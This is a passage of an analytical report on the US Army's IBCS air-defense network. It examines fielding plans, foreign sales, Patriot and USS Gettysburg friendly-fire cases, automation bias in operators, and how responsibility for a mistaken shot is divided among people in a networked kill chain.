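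The Army has 15 Patriot battalions and plans to add four, one of them for Guam. General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, argued in July 2025 that IBCS and LTAMDS would make the existing 15 worth about 30. He reasoned that batteries could break up into smaller groups and spread out (Lacdan, 2025, *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions*).

This is plausible for the area a battalion can defend. A battalion with four batteries of eight launchers could split into eight groups of four, much like the Polish fire units, and protect eight places instead of four. But it would have the same number of launchers and interceptors, so each place would have half as many missiles ready to fire. Splitting 15 battalions this way would not provide any more missiles to defend a single base against a large raid.

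Production will also limit the pace of the change. Laird puts it at just under two battalion sets a year, so equipping 19 battalions from scratch would take about ten years. He argues that the existing contract could support four times that rate for about $720 million a year. The Army would still have to find battalions that were home long enough to convert.

### Guam

Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, has air and naval bases that American forces would depend on in a war with China. Ballistic missiles could arrive from high altitude and cruise missiles from several directions at once, including the side that a traditional Patriot battery's radar does not cover.

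Laird describes IBCS as the central command system for Guam's defense and considers the island the strongest reason to buy more of it. But as long as IBCS cannot assign Navy interceptors, it can be central only to the Army's part of that defense. The Army's part is still incomplete, with the first two LTAMDS radars due on Guam in fiscal year 2027.

### The smaller version

The Army wants a smaller design partly because the current command posts are easy to spot. According to Laird, soldiers should be able to run the system from office buildings and several scattered sites.

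Laird proposes three kinds of equipment set: a light one for units that move often, one that plugs into existing buildings in cities, and a heavier one for permanent sites. Some command posts would run the battle while others moved or stood in reserve, so destroying one post would do much less damage.

Having more, smaller posts on the move would also mean more links to set up and more chances for posts to lose contact with each other. American soldiers in the 2020 test already found the equipment slow to move. Northrop Grumman has not announced that any unit uses its compact version, the IBCS Adaptive Framework.

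### Which other countries are interested?

Northrop Grumman says 20 more nations have expressed interest in IBCS, which can mean anything from a conversation at an arms fair to detailed negotiations. The countries that officials or the company have named are at quite different stages.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Poland | Bought IBCS in 2018 and again in 2024; one squadron fully operational |
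| Germany and Japan | In talks with the US Army in March 2024, with classified discussions beginning |
| Switzerland, the Netherlands and Saudi Arabia | Showed interest, according to Hill in March 2024 |
| Australia | Received a sales pitch in September 2026 |
| Estonia | Two local companies signed agreements with Northrop Grumman in September 2026 |

Northrop Grumman has found local partners in Germany (Diehl Defence) and Japan (Mitsubishi Electric). It also has agreements in Estonia, where one firm would work on integration and another would make masts. All of these agreements are between companies and do not commit any of the three governments to buy anything, though an Estonian defense official attended the signing in Estonia, which shows some government interest.

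Hill's main argument to foreign governments is that they could connect their own radars and launchers to IBCS instead of discarding them. Narew is the first large attempt to do this, so its tests in 2027 and 2028 will matter to other buyers. Hill also said foreign officials kept asking whether the US Army was really about to field the system.

Northrop Grumman is trying to get IBCS included in Australia's new air battle management system, Project Air 6500, for which Lockheed Martin Australia is the prime contractor. In *Northrop Grumman pitches IBCS for Air 6500* (Blenkin, 2026), company vice president Kenn Todorov argues for including it by citing Iran's June 2025 attack on the Al Udeid air base in Qatar, where Patriot crews without IBCS fired some 50 PAC-3 MSE interceptors at 13 ballistic missiles. At about $4 million each, the interceptors cost about $200 million. Northrop Grumman later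 simulated the attack for the US government and found that crews with IBCS would have needed close to one interceptor per missile.

The simulation is secret, so outsiders can't check its assumptions, which strongly affect the result. If each interceptor had an 80% chance of success and crews fired one at each missile, they would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 13 (0.8¹³). For a 90% chance of stopping all 13, each interceptor would need a success rate above 99%. IBCS might still save interceptors by giving crews time to assess the first shot and by preventing accidental double engagements. But a commander who deliberately fired several interceptors at each missile to protect a crowded base might well do the same with IBCS.

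## Can operators catch a wrong track or a bad recommendation?

IBCS depends on soldiers to stop a shot if the software has misidentified a target or recommended the wrong engagement. The Army has published no figures on how often they catch such errors. The best evidence comes from failures of other systems. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a US Navy cruiser shot down an American fighter in 2024. None of these crews used IBCS, which became a formal program more than six years after the Patriot cases, but their job was much the same as an IBCS crew's. They had little time to judge a computer's conclusion about an object they could not see.

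### The British Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on March 22, 2003, a Patriot battery was tracking a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent toward an air base in Kuwait. The symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, coming straight at them. The crew sent a coded radio query (IFF, for "identification friend or foe") and got no reply. They fired in self-defense and killed both airmen.

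The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. They followed the rules of engagement and were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

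The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery did not have it loaded.

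The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The inquiry judged that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly. The summary gives no details of what the headquarters knew about this track.

It also leaves out the firing mode. A crew with a minute to decide whether to engage seems to be operating in semi-automatic mode, but *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) blames both 2003 shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

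US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave a simpler explanation. Its officials said that the failed transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry lists the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Its account is more useful here because it identifies several points at which the Patriot crew might have avoided the mistake even without a working transponder.

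### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at targets before Patriot fired again, so they had units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On April 2, 2003, this safeguard failed. Hawley describes the sequence:

1. Electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
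2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for a shot.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. The PAC-3 interceptor switched on its own seeker, looked for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18.

The pilot died. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He also doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. No public account gives the time available for the decision, but an Army board later concluded that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army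 trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, describes the error a little differently. According to the public summary of its secret report, the system classified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The remedy depends on which account is correct. Better identification could have helped if the software mislabeled a real aircraft, but if the track was a phantom, a second radar might have shown that nothing was there.

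The standby rule added a human decision, but the person making it misunderstood what the machine would do next. An IBCS crew could make the same kind of mistake if the software has advance permission to fire and someone at another post doesn't know it.

### Why a reliable system can still be wrong too often

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, while Patriot engaged nine real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board points out that the roughly 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to happen eventually.

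Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, and an operator who knew only that rate would have far too much confidence in an alert.

Suppose the software detects every real missile and mislabels one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about four false alarms. If there were also nine real missiles, nearly a third of its missile alerts would be wrong, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 if there were 900. A missile alert therefore deserves much more trust during a heavy attack than on a quiet night with many friendly aircraft in the air.

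The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the actual war, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also found that American air defense systems could not reliably share and match tracks, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone", and it recommended connecting the systems better.

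IBCS is a direct answer to the second recommendation. The first is harder to satisfy with equipment alone.

### Hawley on supervising an automated Patriot

According to Hawley, an engineer at one of the main contractors told him that the company had adapted the engagement logic for Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers had little reason to worry about airliners or returning fighters. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the evidence is often ambiguous, and Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they handle ambiguous cases badly.

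When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complex for people to control every step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident, reduced the experience level of its crews and shortened their training. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, and a member of the team that investigated the 2003 shootdowns later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

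Hawley's argument rests on the difference between doing a task and supervising a machine that does it. An operator who handles each engagement knows how the situation developed, but a supervisor has about a minute to notice a problem after long periods without one, work out what is happening and step in. Major General Michael Vane, who had asked the laboratory for help, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

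Errors are harder to catch when the system is usually right. Each correct result gives the crew another reason to skip a check, and fewer checks mean less practice at spotting mistakes. Automation therefore often requires more training, because operators need to understand how the software produces its results. Hawley even says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

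Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could change one part of an engagement and leave the rest to the computer. The 2020 version of IBCS had a similar limitation, since operators could not change the method of fire during an engagement.

After 2003, the Army added oversight of Patriot firing decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. During tests of Patriot software upgrades, crews still made the same kinds of errors when events departed from the script.

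Some of this problem comes from how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hawley complains that serious testing with operators comes so late that little can change afterward. *Machine Failing* (2024) also traces military accidents to flaws in acquisition and software development, using the Patriot shootdowns as one of four case studies. IBCS partly followed this pattern until the failed 2016 test forced a redesign.

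Hawley does not want operators to approve everything by hand. They could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, and distrusting good software can do as much harm as trusting bad software. His essay is a personal account of one weapon and gives no error rates. He says specialists like himself can predict the kinds of error operators will make, but not how often or when.

### Experiments on automation bias

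Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. In an early experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, which makes the study especially relevant to a command post. Both groups used a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended an action that other information contradicted. The crews were just as likely as the individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the wrong advice, but they still missed as many unreported problems.

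Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with a task closer to air defense. They had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. How hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

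These participants were members of the public, and none faced an incoming missile, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for IBCS crews. They do suggest that a short introduction to the software may not be enough training, and the crew experiment gives a reason to doubt that a second operator will catch what the first one missed.

### What the *Gettysburg* inquiry found about shared air pictures

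On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. It mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles. Within about a minute, it fired an interceptor at each. The first aircraft's crew ejected just before it was hit. The second interceptor passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

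*Gettysburg* had a shared air picture, and its crew could use the Link 16 data link and CEC, the Navy's network for pooling radar measurements. The ship had the correct locations for its targets, since both interceptors flew toward real aircraft, but it had the wrong identities for them.

The inquiry found several faults in the information that should have corrected this. *Gettysburg*'s IFF equipment failed intermittently, and at times its data did not match the tracks in CEC. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and had performed badly for weeks. The inquiry also mentions a problem with the Link 16 messages in which aircraft report their own position and identity. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the radar plane overhead had trouble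 with its radar.

The crew had several sources of information, but many of them were impaired on the same night. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was not working, and they believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. An approaching object that sent no friendly reply would therefore look like a missile to them.

Other people had better information. At the time of the first shot, the carrier group's military lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer supervising the battle for the group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. According to the War Zone, the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

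The lawyer's observation came from a disagreement between two pictures. Air defenders normally treat such disagreements as a defect, and DOT&E and the Army both criticized IBCS because its operations centers sometimes showed different tracks. A common picture removes much confusion, but if every screen shows the same wrong symbol, there is no disagreement to warn operators of the error.

The inquiry concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary of the inquiry, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, too little cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. *Gettysburg* had operated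 with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

That list leaves out the equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the problem with IFF data affected other ships too. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system. It also started 15 training initiatives. The spending on the combat system is a good reason to treat the software as a substantial part of the cause, alongside the crew's mistakes.

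### The friendly-fire cases of 2026

On the night of March 1–2, 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM (2026) called the shootdown an apparent friendly-fire incident and said Kuwait had acknowledged it, but did not give a cause. Laird's explanation, that the two countries had failed to combine their radar pictures, is therefore still a theory.

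An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. CENTCOM has preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). The pilot survived, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. A few days later, the military had not released its complete findings (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*).

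Neither case is evidence about IBCS. Official statements have not established what the people who fired saw on their displays, or whether software influenced them.

### Three reviewers and one wrong track

Suppose three people review each proposed shot, for example an operator, the officer in charge of the crew and someone at battalion headquarters. Each misses 10 percent of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same error in

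0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent of cases. But if all three rely on the same wrong track, and one person's miss means that the others miss it too, the figure is 10 percent. The second and third reviewers add nothing.

Real crews probably fall somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of each reviewer's misses that have a common cause, such as a false symbol on every screen. Such a cause defeats all three at once in 0.1*s* of cases. In the remaining cases, each reviewer misses the error independently with probability *q*, where

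*q* = 0.1(1 − *s*) / (1 − 0.1*s*).

The chance that all three miss it is then

0.1*s* + (1 − 0.1*s*)*q*³.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that all three reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One-fifth | about 2% |
| Half | about 5% |
| All | 10% |

Even when only a fifth of the misses have a common cause, the crew lets through about 20 times as many errors as it would with fully independent checks. Adding a fourth reviewer would reduce the share of errors that get through only from 2.05 to 2.00 percent. Giving one of the existing reviewers different evidence, such as the flight schedule or a voice line to the air control center, would be better.

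The example optimistically holds each person's miss rate at 10 percent. If reviewers check less carefully because they know that others will look, or because the software is usually right, that rate will rise and 10 percent will no longer be the upper limit.

More sensors don't always mean more independent evidence. If three radars query an aircraft whose transponder is dead, none will get a reply. An operator might take this as three separate signs of an enemy, though all three have the same cause.

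### How IBCS could prevent the error

Operators' ability to catch errors matters less if the system makes fewer of them, and IBCS has advantages over the equipment of 2003 in this respect. It can compare radars that view the same airspace from different angles. If interference creates a false track on one radar, a second with a clear view should detect nothing there. This check might have saved the F/A-18, as long as the software counted the second radar's failure to detect anything as evidence and the same interference did not affect both radars.

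A wider network can also carry identification data that a battery lacks. In the Tornado case, the isolated Patriot crew had no working IFF reply and only a weak link to people who might have known about the returning aircraft. The British inquiry thought a wider picture would likely have helped, which is the best official support for this argument for IBCS.

Tracking the Tornado from more angles would probably not have saved it on its own. Patriot located the aircraft well enough to hit it, and the aircraft's real flight path met the criteria for classifying a target as a missile. A more accurate track would also have met those criteria unless they had been narrower.

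Earlier detection gives operators more time, which could have helped in the Tornado case because the aircraft's path was about to change. An IBCS crew with a distant Sentinel on the network might have had two or three minutes instead of one. But the extra time helps catch an error only if someone uses it to check the track. In the August 2020 test, officials instead emphasized using it to plan the engagement and save interceptors.

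IBCS could therefore make wrong tracks rarer but the remaining ones harder to catch. Suppose the older equipment produces 100 wrong tracks over some period and reviewers miss 2 percent of them, leading to about two bad shots. Suppose also that reviewers using IBCS miss 5 percent because they depend more on the same picture. IBCS would then have to produce fewer than about 40 wrong tracks in the same period, a reduction of roughly 60 percent, to result in fewer bad shots.

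That seems achievable, given how isolated the Tornado crew was. But the figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones for either system.

### What evidence would settle it

The most direct test would put comparable crews through the same simulated battles, with some crews using traditional Patriot equipment and others using IBCS. Testers would plant the same kinds of errors in both systems: a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, a phantom missile, two tracks with swapped labels, and a recommendation to fire at an empty booster. They would also cause radar and network faults of the kind that produce errors naturally.

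Such a trial would need to measure how many wrong tracks each system creates from the same faults and, separately, how many of those tracks the crew stops and whether people at different posts miss the same ones. Testers would also have to count the real missiles that crews refused to engage, since a crew could avoid every friendly-fire error by never shooting.

The trial would need about 600 planted errors for each system to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 5 percent miss rate from a 2 percent one at the usual standard of statistical significance. The errors would also have to be rare enough to surprise the crews. If one track in 50 were wrong, each system would need about 30,000 simulated tracks, spread over many crews.

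Records from ordinary operations would be cheaper but harder to interpret. If operators overrule only one in 1,000 IBCS recommendations, the software may be very good or the operators may have stopped checking. Investigators could tell the difference only by checking later which recommendations were wrong, including those the operators accepted.

The Army could plant errors in the simulated raids it already runs, but the faults in its simulation tools would be a serious obstacle. For example, a simulator that gives every friendly aircraft a working transponder could not reproduce the Tornado case.

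## Does networked fire control leave no one clearly responsible for a shot?

If a launcher fires at the wrong aircraft, someone should have to answer for it. Critics of automated and networked weapons argue that responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people and machines contribute to a shot. One soldier sets up the radar, another identifies the target, software picks the launcher, and an officer somewhere else approves. Afterward, everyone involved can truthfully say that someone else took the decisive step. The radar crew only supplied readings, the identification officer did not order the shot, the officer who ordered it relied on the identification, and the engineers left the decision to a human.

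This can happen even if everyone is honest and competent. The person who could have stopped the shot may not have known the fact that would have justified stopping it, and whoever did know may have been unaware that a shot was coming.

Nobody appears to have published the criticism that IBCS specifically leaves no one clearly responsible for a shot. The published arguments concern autonomous weapons, AI targeting or large organizations in general, so applying them to IBCS is an inference. Charles Flynn, a retired general who led the Army's forces in the Pacific, criticized the program as "a collision of ambition, urgency, and complexity" at a Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance event (transcript, MDAA 2025), but he was not talking about responsibility for a shot.

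*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes the argument that best fits IBCS. It argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine why a weapon hits one target rather than another, and that handing these steps to AI agents makes human presence in them ineffectual. IBCS also merges data before anyone approves a shot, though not with AI agents as far as is publicly known. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026), which is not about air defense, goes further, arguing that AI targeting divides responsibility among designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders until perhaps none of them fully "owns" the action, and that this helps states evade blame.

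Laird, in *The Solution for Fixing a Command and Control Failure*, instead sees the danger in unconnected air pictures. Both views could be right, since a network might prevent many mistaken shots and still make it harder to determine who is responsible for the rest.

### One mistaken shot

Suppose an American fighter is returning to base with a dead transponder. It is flying in a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, 300 meters from the edge. The radars of Batteries A and B are both on the network, but hills hide the fighter from A's radar most of the time, so the composite track depends mainly on B's. That morning, a sergeant at Battery B recorded the radar's heading half a degree off. At a distance of 60 kilometers, this shifts the track sideways by

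60,000 m × tan 0.5° ≈ 524 meters,

which puts it about 220 meters outside the corridor. The software could detect the offset by comparing the two radars' readings, but it has too few from A.

An officer with identification authority at battalion headquarters sees a low, fast object outside the corridor. It is heading for an airfield and not answering the coded radio query. The officer has 40 seconds to decide and declares it a hostile cruise missile. The software recommends a launcher from Battery C. An engagement officer in Battery A's operations center approves the shot 15 seconds later, and the interceptor's own seeker finds the fighter despite the offset.

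The case is invented, and the Army has not published who would hold each of these jobs in an IBCS unit. The table lists what each person could have done.

| Person | Authority | Information | Time and means to stop the shot | Causal part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant, Battery B | To set up the radar, not to fire | Could have checked the heading; did not know of the shot | Hours beforehand, by correcting the heading | Caused the false position |
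| Radar crew, Battery A | To run the radar | Accurate readings, but few of them | None | Slight |
| Identification officer, battalion | To declare the track hostile | Speed, height, false position and no reply; not told that one radar supplied most of the track | 40 seconds; could declare it unknown or call the air control center | Applied the wrong label |
| Engagement officer, Battery A | To order the shot | The "hostile" label and the recommendation | 15 seconds; could refuse | Ordered the shot |
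| Launcher crew, Battery C | None over this shot | No track | Practically none | Kept the launcher ready |
| Senior commander who wrote the identification rules | To change the rules | Knew that transponders fail | Days beforehand | Allowed the label on weak evidence |
| Software designers | None over the shot | Knew that the correction needs readings from two radars | Months beforehand | Left the weakness off the display |

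The engagement officer had the clearest power to stop the shot but some of the poorest information. The sergeant could have found the original error with a simple check but had no reason to think a pilot's life depended on it that day. No single person had all the authority, information and time needed to stop the shot.

In a self-contained Patriot battery, one unit does more of these jobs. The same captain commands the launchers, the crew in the control station and the soldiers who align the radar. If the radar had problems that morning, the control station crew has probably heard about them. In the IBCS example, three captains share the responsibility that one used to hold, and the battalion commander is the lowest-ranking officer who commands all three batteries.

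But a traditional battery also divides responsibility among several people. The battalion may identify the target, a senior commander writes the rules, and a contractor writes the software. Several causes of the 2003 Tornado shootdown lay outside the battery. If Battery B had been fighting alone with its misaligned radar, it would have seen the fighter in the same wrong place, with no second radar to reveal the error.

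### Shared responsibility and missing responsibility

Critics often confuse the complaint that too many people are responsible for a shot with the complaint that nobody is. Jiang and Naumov (2025) separate the two precisely in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They count a person as responsible for a bad outcome if that person could have taken an action that would have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. Responsibility is diffuse if several people meet this test, and there is a gap if nobody does.

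In their example of diffusion, two factories pollute a river whose fish would survive pollution from only one of them. Either factory could have saved the fish by stopping, and each can blame the other. In their example of a gap, a prisoner will be executed unless a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. Neither supports it, and neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

The mistaken shot resembles the polluted river. It needed both a hostile label and an approval, so either officer could have prevented it, and they share responsibility. The sergeant is not responsible under this test, because the identification officer might have declared the fighter hostile even if the screen had shown its correct position. That seems too lenient, and it shows how much the answer depends on the definition of responsibility.

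A small change to the network would bring the case closer to the clemency example. Suppose that whenever one operations center refuses a shot, the software offers it to another, whose officer would approve it. Neither engagement officer could prevent the shot alone. If identification could also pass between posts this way, nobody could prevent the shot alone. This redundancy is useful when an enemy destroys a command post, but it also makes each officer replaceable. It is not public whether IBCS offers a refused shot to a second center.

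Eliminating diffusion of responsibility would make blame for a shot easier to assign, but it would probably also make mistakes more common. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies decisions that people make one after another, each knowing the earlier steps. It proves that such a process can avoid diffusion only if it hands the whole choice to one person at some point. Even that is not enough if someone else could also have blocked the outcome. To concentrate responsibility for a shot completely, the Army would therefore have to take away everyone else's power to stop it.

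It may be better to accept that different people answer for different things. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use a looser test of responsibility, based on whether a person contributed to an outcome and could have made that contribution less likely. They show that unless one person can dictate the result, a decision process can rule out gaps in responsibility only by allowing people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. In the example, responsibility would be divided but fairly clear, since the sergeant would answer for the heading, the identification officer for the label, and the engagement officer for firing without asking what the label was based on.

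### The problem of many hands

Writing about government officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because many people contribute to an organization's decisions in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands, but he did not conclude that individuals escape blame. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds people responsible to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also rejects many of the excuses that officials offer.

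One excuse is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that worked for one person, it would work for everyone who could have taken the same step, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. On this view, an engagement officer cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that a second operations center would have approved the shot anyway.

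Ignorance that results from negligence is no excuse either. To be responsible, a senior official need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. The commander in the example did not know that this fighter's transponder would fail, but anyone who writes identification rules should expect some transponders to fail. The engagement officer has a better excuse, having had only 15 seconds to decide and no sign on the screen that the track was weak.

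The Army also addresses the problem of many hands by having commanders delegate engagement authority through a formal chain, so there should always be an officer whose job it was to decide. Under Army Regulation 600-20, the service's policy on command, commanders who assign responsibility and authority to subordinates keep overall responsibility for what their commands do. If the chain works as intended, an investigator can quickly find out who approved the shot and who gave that officer the authority.

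This is a strong reply to the claim that nobody is in charge. It is weaker against the complaint about information, because an officer with the right to decide may still lack the facts. It also depends on orders that clearly assign each decision to one crew. Otherwise, after a network failure, two crews might each reasonably think the decision was theirs, or that it was the other's.

Thompson concedes that blaming individuals has a limit. Even after investigators have found every personal fault, the faults may seem small next to the harm, as when a pilot dies after a heading error of half a degree and a hurried identification. For such cases, he proposes making named people responsible for the organization's design, with a duty to find and correct its weaknesses before the next accident.

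### Machines that nobody can predict

The term "responsibility gap" entered this debate through a narrower argument about machines that learn from experience. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of such machines cannot, in principle, predict their behavior, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. Society would have to give up the machines or live with the gap.

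*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that the more the machine acts on its own reasons, the less sense it makes to blame its designers or the officer who sent it, and that punishing the machine makes no sense. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

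Neither argument fits IBCS well. There is no public evidence that its software learns during operations, and engineers can usually explain why a fixed rule produced a bad recommendation. A human also approves each ordinary shot, and Sparrow accepts that requiring such approval avoids the dilemma in the short to medium term. He treats accidents differently from the crime in his example. He writes that sometimes nobody can justly take the blame for a death in war, but that this makes a weapon unethical only if the weapon typically causes such deaths.

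Sparrow doubts that human approval will last, however, because faster combat puts pressure on armies to let machines decide, and in time the operator may become a disadvantage. IBCS faces the same pressure in a raid of dozens of missiles. If a commander authorizes the computer in advance to fire, nobody approves the particular shot, but someone still chose the criteria, the area and the time limit. The commander can answer for those choices if the software is predictable. If the Army later let a learning system rank threats or choose targets in ways its engineers could not explain, Matthias's argument would apply much more directly.

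*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap in responsibility. If the IBCS software were unpredictable, a commander who knew this and used it anyway could answer for that choice.

### The operator as a "moral crumple zone"

When a complicated system fails, people may blame the wrong person rather than no one. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator nearest to an automated system's failure may take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

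Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Early news reports blamed human error, although the plant's design had misled the operators and its managers had ignored earlier trouble with the filters. Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had spent most of their careers supervising automation had to fly by hand. Many reports focused on the pilots, although the manufacturer already knew that the sensors could ice up and the airline had not yet replaced them on that aircraft.

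The engagement officer in the mistaken shot is an obvious candidate for this role. The officer's name is on the approval, the decision is easy to describe in a headline, and the sergeant's error happened hours earlier at another battery. The Army and its contractor would find it more convenient to blame a hasty officer than a flaw in a system they want to field and export.

The inquiry into the USS *Gettysburg*, which fired on two friendly fighters in 2024, only partly supports this concern. It found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, 2025). It also found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it (The Washington Times, 2025). But the captain had the authority to fire and much more control than the typical victim Elish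 describes, and the inquiry did not blame him alone.

The findings are clearer than what happened to the people involved. The captain left the ship after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted inquiry does not show whether the U.S. Navy removed him for cause. The Navy says only that it took "appropriate accountability actions". Outsiders can't tell whether anyone responsible for training or equipment faced consequences.

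Operators do not always take the blame. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the fault, and investigators had spent months tracing the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of them. This suggests that early blame is the most likely to be unfair. For IBCS, recorded data could show which radar had supplied the track and what had appeared on each screen, which could help if investigators used it before officials named a culprit. But investigators who searched the same records quickly would find the officer who pressed the button long before they found the wrong heading.

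### What would meaningful human control require?

Many governments and campaigners want weapons to remain under "meaningful human control", but they often leave the phrase undefined. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. Although developed for autonomous weapons, the conditions are just as useful for testing a system in which a human approves each shot, because they require more than a human's presence.

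Tracking means that the whole system, including its operators, responds to the facts and moral reasons that matter. The paper describes image software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. In the mistaken shot, the reason to fire was supposed to be that the object was an enemy missile, but the rule labeled it hostile because it was flying low and fast outside the corridor with no transponder reply. A friendly fighter can match that description, so the rule did not reliably track the difference between friend and enemy. Better criteria or an independent check could correct this.

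Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This requirement can go unmet if programmers know the system's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while commanders accept their responsibility but overestimate the system.

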